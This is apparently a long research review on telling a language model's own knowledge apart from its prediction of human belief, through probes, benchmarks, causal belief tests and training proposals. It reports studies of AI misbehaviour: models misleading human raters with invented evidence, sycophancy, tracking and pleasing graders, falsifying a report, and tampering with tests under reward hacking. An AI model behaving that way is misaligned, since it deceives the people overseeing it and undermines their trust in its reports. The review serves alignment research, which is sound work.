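The search did worse without labels. CCS, which doesn't use them, recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions from both characters, as its inventors intended. It was also sensitive to wording. In one model, Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a dataset used the same template, and none of it when the templates varied.

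These models are now old and small, and later tests have been less encouraging. Mallen and colleagues flagged Bob's hard questions with an AUC of up to 0.95 by checking whether the probes' outputs looked unusual. Johnston and colleagues tried many such detectors on quirky models in 2025, but none worked across all models and tasks.

### Measurements that can be faked

Another early benchmark paper, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to reproducing the ambiguity of easy labels. In each of its four datasets, several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened, but sometimes all of them are positive when it didn't.

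One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, runs code for a protector and a robber, and then checks the contents' shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector's code has rigged the other two checks to always pass. All three measurements therefore indicate a diamond even though it is gone.

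Roger and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a classifier for whether the diamond was really there. They had correct labels only for simple "trusted" programs. For the rest, they had only the measurements. In the trusted programs, the measurements always matched the truth, so the labels fit "the diamond is there" and "every measurement will be positive" equally well.

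A probe trained on correct labels can still be badly wrong. Another dataset consists of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may try to fool its auditor instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below an AUC of 0.5 at separating real successes from fake ones, so they usually rated fake successes above real ones.

Methods that also used the measurements on untrusted examples did better. One trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests tampering that only partly worked. This method beat the simple baselines on the diamonds, the stories, and a third dataset, about properties of text. No method beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

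Probing after concept erasure looks especially relevant to human belief. This method finds the direction in the activations that separates examples with all-positive measurements from the others, removes it, and then trains a probe on the trusted labels. Researchers could similarly remove the direction that predicts people's opinions and then train a probe on easy questions, because they can ask people for opinions on hard questions even when nobody knows the answers.

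People are usually right, so erasing the direction that predicts their opinions would probably also remove much of the information about truth. The diamond results are consistent with this, since concept erasure did best there when fakes were common relative to real diamonds. Looking for disagreement would instead miss misconceptions that nearly everyone shares, just as it would miss tampering that fooled every sensor.

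### How closely these tests resemble human belief

| | Quirky models | Measurement tampering | Human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival to the truth | Bob's answer | Whether every measurement will be positive | What a person would say |
| How the model learned it | Fine-tuning on one simple rule per dataset | Fine-tuning on the measurements | Pre-training on human text |
| Do the probe's labels contradict it? | Yes, wherever Alice and Bob disagree | No | Not if people are right about every labelled question |

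The last row matters most for interpreting the quirky models. Alice accepts 23 + 41 = 64 and Bob rejects it, so a probe that reads Bob's answer does badly on Alice's labels. But those labels don't show whether the probe has found the truth or only what the model is about to output. A closer test of human belief would be to train the probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, then check which of them it follows when they disagree.

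Mallen and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own test. They assume that a model tracks the truth on questions people can check and may stop doing so on others. They point out that a model might instead use the same untruthful mechanism for every question and happen to give wrong answers only where nobody can check. A model that always predicts what people would say is one example.

Bob is also much simpler than a real person. The model learned his rule from thousands of examples, and his name shows when it applies. The mistake about capitals is perhaps the most humanlike in the set, but the fine-tuned models hardly learned it. The floor on that dataset was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, too close to show whether a probe had recovered anything.

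Ordinary training can produce something like Bob without anyone teaching it directly, at least on a small scale. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on 10,000 invented documents, whose authors believed different sets of statements. A linear probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations. Setting the starting activations to the average for one type made the network write that type's statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to predict authors' beliefs because doing so helped it continue their documents.

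But a model can predict an author's beliefs when the text gives clues about the author without representing those beliefs in every other text. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that, in most contexts, a model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows. They suspect that Bob's answers were always present partly because fine-tuning overwrote other computations, which left more room to represent his answers. An ordinary person's views would be useful in far more texts than Jennifer Aniston's, so a model may be more likely to represent them all the time.

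### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues proposed evaluation-conditioned training in August 2026. This method leaves evaluators' mistakes in the feedback. Developers describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when they use the model.

The details of their experiment on addition problems affect how much it proves. The prompts gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which stood for a number $s$ between 0.5 and 1.5. When a user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for rejecting it and $s$ for approving it. When the answer was right, it earned nothing for rejecting it and 1 or $s$, whichever was larger, for approving it. Leaving aside a bonus for varied outputs, the average rewards follow from these rules:

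| Strategy | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer honestly | 1 | 1.125 |
| Always agree | 1 | 1.125 |
| Agree only with right answers, or when $s$ is above 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

If a model can't see the description, training doesn't favor honesty over constant agreement, because both get the same reward. Harris and colleagues found that models trained without the descriptions were 51.5% accurate, about what constant agreement would get. Shuffling the descriptions gave 48.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. Correct descriptions raised average accuracy to 73.8%, though results varied widely between runs.

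But half of the evaluators in training had an $s$ below 1, and with them a model already did best by answering honestly. Asking for a suggestibility of zero only extended a pattern that training had rewarded. This request doesn't test whether a model can go beyond the best evaluator it has seen.

The other experiment is stricter in this respect because every evaluator was biased. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political articles, labelling each with one of four editorial perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked the model for articles from an "unbiased" perspective, which the training had not included. The responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels.

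Before this training, the same model gave even-handed responses 82.0% of the time when asked to be unbiased. Adding labels closed a little under half of the gap between that figure and the one for training without labels. The model may have found a middle position easily because it already had a concept of "unbiased" and the biases in training pointed in opposite directions. One AI model wrote the training articles and a closely related one graded the results, so the grader may have favoured writing similar to that of the first model. Harris and colleagues therefore treat the numbers as evidence only of the effect's direction.

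Neither experiment included a mistake that all the evaluators shared, which is the case that matters for telling truth from human belief. Suppose developers describe their evaluators as laypeople, graduates and professors. On an ordinary question, perhaps 50% of laypeople, 75% of graduates and 95% of professors give the right answer, so the trend points towards the truth. On a question where a whole field relies on a mistaken theory that few laypeople have heard of, the figures might be 50%, 30% and 5%. A model that continued this trend would be even more confident in the wrong answer when asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator.

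The model could avoid this if it took "ideal" to mean "always right". Harris and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model instead uses the description as a clue to which real evaluator is judging. No real evaluator is always right, so the model might then predict the judgment of the best one it considers plausible, which would be a very clever person. They expect a model to take even hypothetical evaluators seriously to some extent, but they are uncertain and say the question needs more attention.

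They also consider the objection that the descriptions will be inaccurate. They reply that it is easier to describe how one gives feedback than to give the feedback one would like to give. This is reasonable for known weaknesses, such as being easily swayed. It is less convincing for misconceptions, because evaluators who hold one can't list it among their faults. Developers could test this by giving every evaluator in training the same mistake, such as Bob's rule for sums, without mentioning it in the descriptions. If asking for an ideal evaluator still produced correct sums, the method would have avoided a mistake that all its evaluators made.

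### Recording claims and facts separately

The Scientist AI proposal applies a similar idea to a model's whole training data by recording who said what. Its original version, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) describe how such a system would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true".

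They treat whether someone made a claim and whether the claim is true as separate yes-or-no variables. For example, the training data might correctly record that a Flat Earth Society web page claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but the predictor has to estimate whether the Earth is accelerating that way.

A second component, the explainer, suggests unobserved variables that might account for a record. For any record of someone making a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the explainer to include whether the claim is true as one of these variables. Training then adjusts the predictor's probability for that variable according to how well the variable helps explain the data. The requirement is meant to train the predictor to estimate truth even in fields where almost all the data consists of claims.

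A small calculation shows how this could correct a popular mistake. Suppose that ten articles say polygraphs work, and that an author who looks into such a question is right 70% of the time. If all ten authors looked into it independently, the articles multiply the odds that polygraphs work by

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800.$$

If nine of the articles copied the tenth, together they multiply the odds by only about 2.3, and a few controlled trials could outweigh them. The records include each claim's source and date, which would help the predictor detect the copying.

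But requiring a variable for "polygraphs work" doesn't determine what the predictor uses it for. The most useful thing to know when predicting popular articles is whether the claim is popular, so training might turn the variable into a measure of popularity unless something ties it to the truth.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the variable has to fit a great deal of other evidence, including the sentence's paraphrases, translations, implications and contradictions, and any relevant measurements. They argue that facts usually cause beliefs, so that one fact can explain claims by many authors in many settings, and that a variable with some other meaning would compress the data less well. The argument is plausible for facts that people can observe. It is weakest for shared misconceptions, where the claims have a common cause other than the fact. Bengio and colleagues present it as an assumption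 to test.

Consistency across paraphrases and implications can't separate a model's own knowledge from its prediction of human belief, since a coherent person's beliefs are consistent in the same way. Most of the separation comes from measurements and proofs, which are in effect labels. Scientist AI is therefore partly a form of easy-to-hard generalisation, from claims that someone has measured to claims that nobody has. One clear advantage over training on questions that people find easy is that a measurement can contradict what everyone believes.

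Human judgement can still enter when someone decides what counts as a fact. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain account from LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works on the proposal, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The statement is true, but experts had to interpret measurements to reach that causal conclusion. If developers enter such conclusions as facts, the predictor may learn that "X is so" means "experts have concluded X". Bengio and colleagues would instead record scientists' theories as claims, which reduces this risk but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

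For claims that haven't been measured, the predictor is supposed to report the probability that the evidence supports. An ideal scientist would reach the same conclusion, so it does no harm if "X is so" comes to mean that such a scientist would think X. It would be a problem if the variable represented only what actual scientists think. Ideal and actual scientists agree on any claim that has been measured properly.

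Even if the variables had the right meaning, the predictor could contain knowledge that its outputs omit. Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly addresses eliciting latent knowledge, because the network may contain beliefs that it can't express as statements. Their convergence results describe what happens with enough data and computation, so they don't rule out such hidden knowledge in a network of realistic size.

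Nobody appears to have tested the central claim yet. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described the design and an experiment on whether ordinary language models notice changes to their own activations, but no trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues propose tests for future versions, such as asking about the same claim as "someone wrote X" and as "X is so", and checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. These tests would show whether the predictor treats the two forms differently, but a predictor that used "X is so" for expert opinion could pass them.

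They plan to train the predictor from scratch but suggest that fine-tuning an ordinary language model could provide early evidence. Such a model might already have a human-belief feature that the new training could reuse, which would make the test harder. Researchers could choose a field where measurements have overturned the expert view, and remove those measurements and everything written after them from the training data. If indirect evidence from other fields points to the right answer, the predictor should give the old expert view a low probability but still predict that experts would assert it.

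## Identifying belief by what the model acts on

How a model uses a feature might show whether the feature is the model's own knowledge or its prediction of human belief, even if the feature's answers never do. People act on what they believe, so perhaps a feature is the model's belief only if the model acts on it in the same way.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree:

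- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability, and gives the same answer when someone rephrases a statement.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model tends to use it, in a role appropriate for belief, to work out its output.

The human-belief feature passes the accuracy test on any dataset researchers can build, because they can only score answers to settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein list "true and believed by most Westerners" among the properties that coincide with truth on such datasets. They would leave out the question of whether most people benefit from multivitamins, although they would like to know what models believe about it. Testing accuracy on disputed questions like this one could rule out the human-belief feature, but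 researchers don't have the labels to do so.

Requiring coherence excludes little, since a representation of a coherent person's beliefs would also meet the requirement. Uniformity doesn't favour truth either. What a person would say is the same kind of property whether the subject is bridges or history, so one direction might represent it for both. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it makes a representation useful to researchers, and they cite evidence that truth may not be represented uniformly.

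The remaining criterion is how the model uses a representation. A model trained to predict text constantly uses representations of what humans believe, so influencing the output isn't enough to make a representation the model's own belief. The representation must also play a role that only a belief about the world would play.

Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then picks the newspaper, this is evidence that it uses the altered feature to choose. But people also think umbrellas keep them dry, so altering the feature for human belief might have the same effect. A better example would use a question on which the model's own belief and its prediction of human belief differ.

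### The bridge and the poll

Suppose a model has read an unpublished inspection report on a new bridge. It gives the bridge a 0.3 probability of holding under a heavy load and predicts that 90% of the public think it will hold. Its first task is to accept or decline a bet that gains ten points if the bridge holds and loses ten if it collapses. Its second is to forecast a poll on whether people think the bridge will hold.

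At a probability of 0.3, the bet loses four points on average, so the model declines. Researchers then alter one feature at a time:

| Change | Bet on the bridge | Forecast of the poll |
|---|---|---|
| None | Decline | 90% yes |
| Raise feature A from 0.3 to 0.9 | Accept | 90% yes |
| Lower feature B from 0.9 to 0.2 | Decline | 20% yes |

Feature A affects the bet, so it is the model's belief about the bridge, while feature B affects only the forecast, so it is the model's prediction of what people believe. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which features each task depends on, but not whether the bridge will hold.

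The unpublished report separates the two features. Without it, the model might treat public confidence as evidence about the bridge, and altering B would then also change the bet. The payoff matters too, because a model selling tickets to cross the bridge would have good reason to act on what people think.

The same test could in principle distinguish the model's own knowledge from expert opinion. A feature that represents what engineers think should affect the model's forecast of a poll of engineers, but it should affect the model's bet only if the model relies on the engineers' judgement.

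Offering a language model a bet is a weak test of what it believes because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. A real test would use a decision the model has been trained to get right, such as choosing a route for a heavy lorry.

### Altering features in real models

Researchers have altered belief-like features, though apparently not in a test that set popular belief against a model's own estimate in this way. (One of the ELK prize proposals also altered a predictor's state, but it judged the effect by a reporter's answers, which a bad reporter could fake.)

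In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a question such as "What is the capital of France?" along with a claim that the answer was New York. They measured how easily they could decode each answer from the activations while the model reasoned. Amplifying one answer steered the model's final choice to that answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

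This shows that the representation affects what the model says, but the paper defines a belief as whatever guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. Under this definition, a model that goes along with a user counts as believing the user. In Gemma 3 27B, Paris was dominant when the prompt contained only the question, and New York when the prompt called the user's input authoritative.

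Acting on a claim doesn't prove that a model believes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven. But it often abandoned them when challenged, and its activations for them still differed from those for claims it had learned as true. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on documents written as if a claim were true, the model usually kept the belief when challenged, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

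Other experiments altered a truth direction and checked whether related answers changed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that moving a premise towards "false" in Llama 2 13B made the conclusions that follow from it less probable and contradictory ones more probable. A feature representing a coherent person's beliefs would behave the same way, so this experiment tests coherence more than whose beliefs the feature represents.

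Research on sycophancy comes closest to separating the two features. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the suggestion began to affect the activations at the last word around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer in layers 17 and later. A small set of attention heads carried the suggestion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without a suggestion. In two other models, more heads carried the suggestion.

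So a model can process somebody's opinion separately from the answer it would otherwise give, but that opinion was in the prompt. The model learned popular beliefs about polygraphs during training, and they may already be part of the answer that the later layers retrieve.

A model may be using a feature even if altering that feature has no effect. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that strengthening the model's representation of a story character's belief hardly changed its answers unless they also weakened its representation of what was true.

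Whether altering a belief changes what the model does can also depend on the layer. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that researchers could still decode a belief in a model's upper layers, but altering it there no longer changed the recommendation. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small grid. They could decode much of what it needed to know, but the changes they tried gave them little control over its moves. Swapping in the written reasoning from another decision gave them much more control. A fair version of the bridge test would therefore alter both features at several layers and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size.

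### One belief from sixteen answers

Researchers can also look for a belief in a model's behaviour without examining its activations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion into two tests of a stated probability. The model's choices should shift consistently as the probability rises, and the probability should reflect all of the model's knowledge that is relevant to the decision.

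Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 20% chance of having a disease. If the patients it decides to treat turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions drew on information missing from the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy in medical tasks, but it was small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took this further in September 2026 by inferring a belief from many answers. They tested nine models in three domains:

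- screening patients for chronic kidney disease
- working out who is a werewolf in a game where some players lie about their roles
- predicting which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

For each of 500 cases per domain, they asked for sixteen outputs. Three were judgements of how likely the unknown was, including one numerical probability. The other thirteen were decisions that depended on that likelihood, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these decisions were equivalent. For example, screening anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of disease is equivalent to counting a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, or to taking a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

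They assumed that one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all sixteen outputs. For each yes-or-no decision $j$,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z)}{1 - \Pr(\text{yes} \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

$\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the level of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and how sharply it switches. For illustration, if $\beta_j$ is 3 and the switching point is 0.2, a model with a belief of 0.3 says yes about 83% of the time. Smolin and Wilder fitted these parameters on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

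For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, but they were much worse for weaker models. In the best models, a single stated probability was also a good measure of the hidden belief. Its predictive performance above chance was over 90% of that achieved by using all the other answers. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted less well, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

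None of the tasks tested whether the model distinguishes truth from human opinion. Smolin and Wilder never asked it what doctors would think of a patient or what other players thought of a suspect. In the survey domain, the truth is a fact about how people respond. A model that based all sixteen answers on what a typical doctor would conclude could look just as coherent as one that used its own estimate. They also tried a version with two hidden numbers, which predicted no better. That result isn't evidence against a separate human-belief feature, because none of the outputs required one.

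The werewolf game could supply the missing comparison. Researchers could ask a model both whether a suspect is a werewolf and how many other players will vote against the suspect. The transcripts record the roles and the votes, and the two answers differ when a werewolf lies well. The players were language models, so this would test predictions of other players' beliefs, not specifically human ones.

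### Text predictors

A model trained only to predict text is unaffected by what happens to the bridge. When it continues a story about someone offered a bet, it predicts what that person would do. The human-belief feature may therefore affect the bet as well as the poll, in which case the test would give the wrong answer or no answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein dispute the broader claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs. Training rewards a model for predicting text, but tracking the truth may be one way it does this. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but still produced creatures that track the truth in some areas.

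In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in records of human chess games, without giving them the rules. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy and distinguished games by strong and weak players. When Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% when the internal board was left unchanged. Altering the network's internal representation of player skill made it play better or worse, while over 98% of its moves stayed legal.

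The network therefore had one feature for the state of the game and another for the people playing it, and they had different effects. This suggests a version of the bridge test for text predictors that uses text that depends on the bridge and not on anyone's opinion of it, such as strain gauge readings from a load test. The chess result doesn't show that the test would work on misconceptions, because the moves themselves determine the position of the pieces.

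There is a more general argument for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's choices between alternative goals reveal a model of its environment. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, then

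$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an action that works half the time, the probability recovered from the choices of an agent with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.2$ has an error of at most 0.11. An agent that relied on a popular mistake about how much weight a girder can bear would fail too often to meet the theorem's condition. But the theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment, and it doesn't identify which activations contain the agent's world model. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered this way from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

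### Models that aim to please

Training on ratings can also make this test fail. Suppose raters judge the model's decision about the bridge before anyone knows whether it holds. A model trained to get high ratings might accept the bet because it predicts that the raters expect the bridge to hold. Altering the human-belief feature would then change the model's decision, and the test would wrongly identify that feature as the model's own belief about the bridge.

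We can't infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour without some assumption about its goals. Yamin and colleagues assume that how much an agent values an outcome depends only on its action and the true state of the world. They note that without such a restriction, one could explain any pattern of choices without attributing any belief about the world to the agent. The assumption doesn't hold for an agent that cares about raters' opinions.

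Researchers could tell the model that the raters will see whether the bridge held before they judge its decision. The model would then have to use its own estimate of whether the bridge will hold to win their approval. This works only if the model accepts what it is told, though the reward-seeking experiments on o3 suggest that what a model has learned about its grader can change its behavior.

There is also evidence that a model can agree with someone while representing that they are wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with correct and incorrect users on questions the model knew the answer to. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B but nearly unrelated by layer 25. Strengthening the direction for agreement with incorrect users made the model agree with them more often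 and left its agreement with correct users largely unchanged.

Developers could make the test unreliable by training a model to pass it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained small models to treat any claim inside a special tag as true. They then rewarded one of the models for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. That model's scores improved on several measures of belief, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding a model for one of these measures makes the measures harder to trust.

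### Different representations for different tasks

The test may also give different answers in different tasks. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Different features might guide its calculations and its criticism.

A model may also infer what someone believes only when a question requires it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model stores references to characters and objects as it reads a story, then uses them to retrieve a character's belief when asked. If models handle public opinion similarly, the human-belief feature might be absent while the model processes the bet. Researchers would then have to look for each feature separately in each task.

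Smolin and Wilder's results are encouraging for strong models, since one number predicted decisions across different wordings. But similar behaviour doesn't require a shared representation. They also sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from two models, and differences in reasoning explained about half of the variation in stated probabilities. The bridge test should therefore give the model the same reasoning before both tasks.

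Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would in some sense have beliefs but no single representation of them. Researchers could still apply the causal test to one kind of decision at a time, but a search for a single truth direction would miss most of what the model knew.

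## Why the problem is expected to grow with capability

Most of the models in these experiments know little that people don't. Researchers have given four reasons to expect human belief to cause more trouble in more capable models. One is about how much it would matter if a search found the wrong feature, and the other three are about how likely that is.

### Models will know more that people don't

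Suppose that people are right about 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and that a model's own estimate is right about those 70 and some others. A probe that reads human belief instead of that estimate gets two more questions wrong than the model if the model is right about 72, and 25 more if the model is right about 95.

The questions that only the model gets right may be the most important ones. Suppose a model discovers a weakness in an encryption algorithm that experts consider secure. A probe that read the model's prediction of expert opinion would wrongly classify the algorithm as secure.

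This argument is the hardest of the four to dispute, but it concerns how much harm finding the wrong feature would do, not how likely that is. More disagreement could make the two features easier to separate. If each feature has the value "yes" on half of the 100 questions, the correlation between them is 0.96 when they differ on two questions and 0.5 when they differ on 25. The disagreement may also shrink again, because people learn what models discover and later models train on what people then write.

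Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like what a human would call true. If he was right, early successes are hard to interpret. He favoured label-free methods partly because they can treat questions that people can answer the same way as questions that only a superhuman model can answer, so success on the easier kind would be evidence about the harder kind. But if a weak model has a feature for human belief and none for its own knowledge, a search can't confuse the two. A method isn't really tested until a model has both features, so it could work well for years and then fail without warning.

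### Better models predict people better

A language model that predicts text more accurately has to predict people's mistakes more accurately too. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expected future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say. They were concerned that such a model, when trained on human judgements, might simply output those judgements.

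The evidence that the problem will grow with capability is mostly indirect. Probes have found representations of story characters' beliefs and of common maths errors, but these were in small models, and the experiments didn't establish whether the representations become more prominent as models improve.

Better prediction might make a general human-belief feature less prominent. A capable model can tell from a few words whether it is reading a doctor or a worried patient and predict each separately, which makes an estimate of what "a person" would say less useful. Predicting mistakes can also require knowing the right answer. For example, being able to solve an inequality helps a model predict that a student will solve it incorrectly. The same training could therefore strengthen both the human-belief feature and the feature for the model's own knowledge, and this argument doesn't establish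 which would gain more.

### Translation may become more expensive

The complexity counterexample from Christiano and colleagues assumes that translating a model's knowledge becomes more complex as the model grows, while simulating a person does not. Simulating a person therefore becomes relatively simpler as models improve, especially if their concepts also become less like ours.

It isn't clear whether the concepts of more capable models will diverge from human ones. Højmark and colleagues point out that larger models tend to develop more general representations, which might make human concepts easier to locate in them. But they add that extensive reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, could push its concepts towards ones that ordinary text describes badly.

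One of the 2023 experiments measured how directly models represented the answers to ordinary language tasks. Linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels, so the answers were not completely linear in the layer that Burns and colleagues examined. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's faulty labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Even fine-tuning on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier for a linear probe to recover. People can answer all of these questions, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would represent something people have no concepts for.

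This argument is also in some tension with the previous one. If models get better at predicting people, their model of people presumably gets more elaborate, so simulating a person would eventually take more compute. A reporter that does its own simulation could avoid the extra compute by using a cruder model of people, as long as its answers still matched the labels. A linear probe does no simulation of its own, so its result depends on whether the model's own answer is as easy to read as its prediction of the human answer.

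### Training on ratings rewards tracking the rater

Agents with the best possible scores copy an evaluator's learnable mistakes (Theorem 5.1). A more capable model can presumably learn more of those mistakes, so it might learn more about the evaluator from the same ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The training rewards came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement. On the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

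The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

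But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious flaws in the experiment. The code cut the passages so short that, by the paper's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage. In the paper's reproduction of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

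When they gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in their reproduction it had fallen as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so the result for programs might still hold, although the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

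Wen and colleagues defended the missing passage as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long article either. That reasonably justifies limiting what the reward model could see, but the language model also couldn't see most of the passage, so it usually had no better answer to hide. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns when it lacks the information to answer correctly. The worry about capable models is that they will know the right answer and still earn more reward by giving the one that raters expect. In the corrected version of the experiment, answering correctly was a good way to earn reward.

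Højmark and colleagues have stronger evidence that a model can come to depend on what it thinks its evaluator wants. They tested whether versions of o3 would break a promise, and used the same method to test harmless coding habits, such as choosing between single and double quotation marks. In the invented documents, the grader's preferred style conflicted with that of the users, OpenAI's leaders or European Union law.

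On average across 14 coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier versions did, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The gap between the o3 versions also appeared in a second test of honesty, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

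Training that rewards cheating may have a similar effect. On short programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points. Another group had trained a version of the model in a way that led it to tamper with its tests, and that version shifted by 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 to 15 points.

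The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the trend was mixed on two of the four main coding tasks. The graders were also automated. When a grader runs a program's tests, its verdict on whether the program works is usually correct, so tracking that verdict is often much the same as tracking the truth.

There is also some evidence from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model represented training tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from those that were hard to cheat on. This difference grew during training. Pushing the activations away from the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. If training on people's ratings similarly strengthens a representation of the rater, a label-free search for truth could more easily find that representation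 instead.

### Students that outdo their supervisors

The main experimental evidence against this pessimism comes from 2023, when Burns, by then at OpenAI, and his colleagues used weak models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the student recovered, using the same kind of formula as Mallen and colleagues did for quirky models. The floor is the supervisor's accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitates its supervisor recovers none of it.

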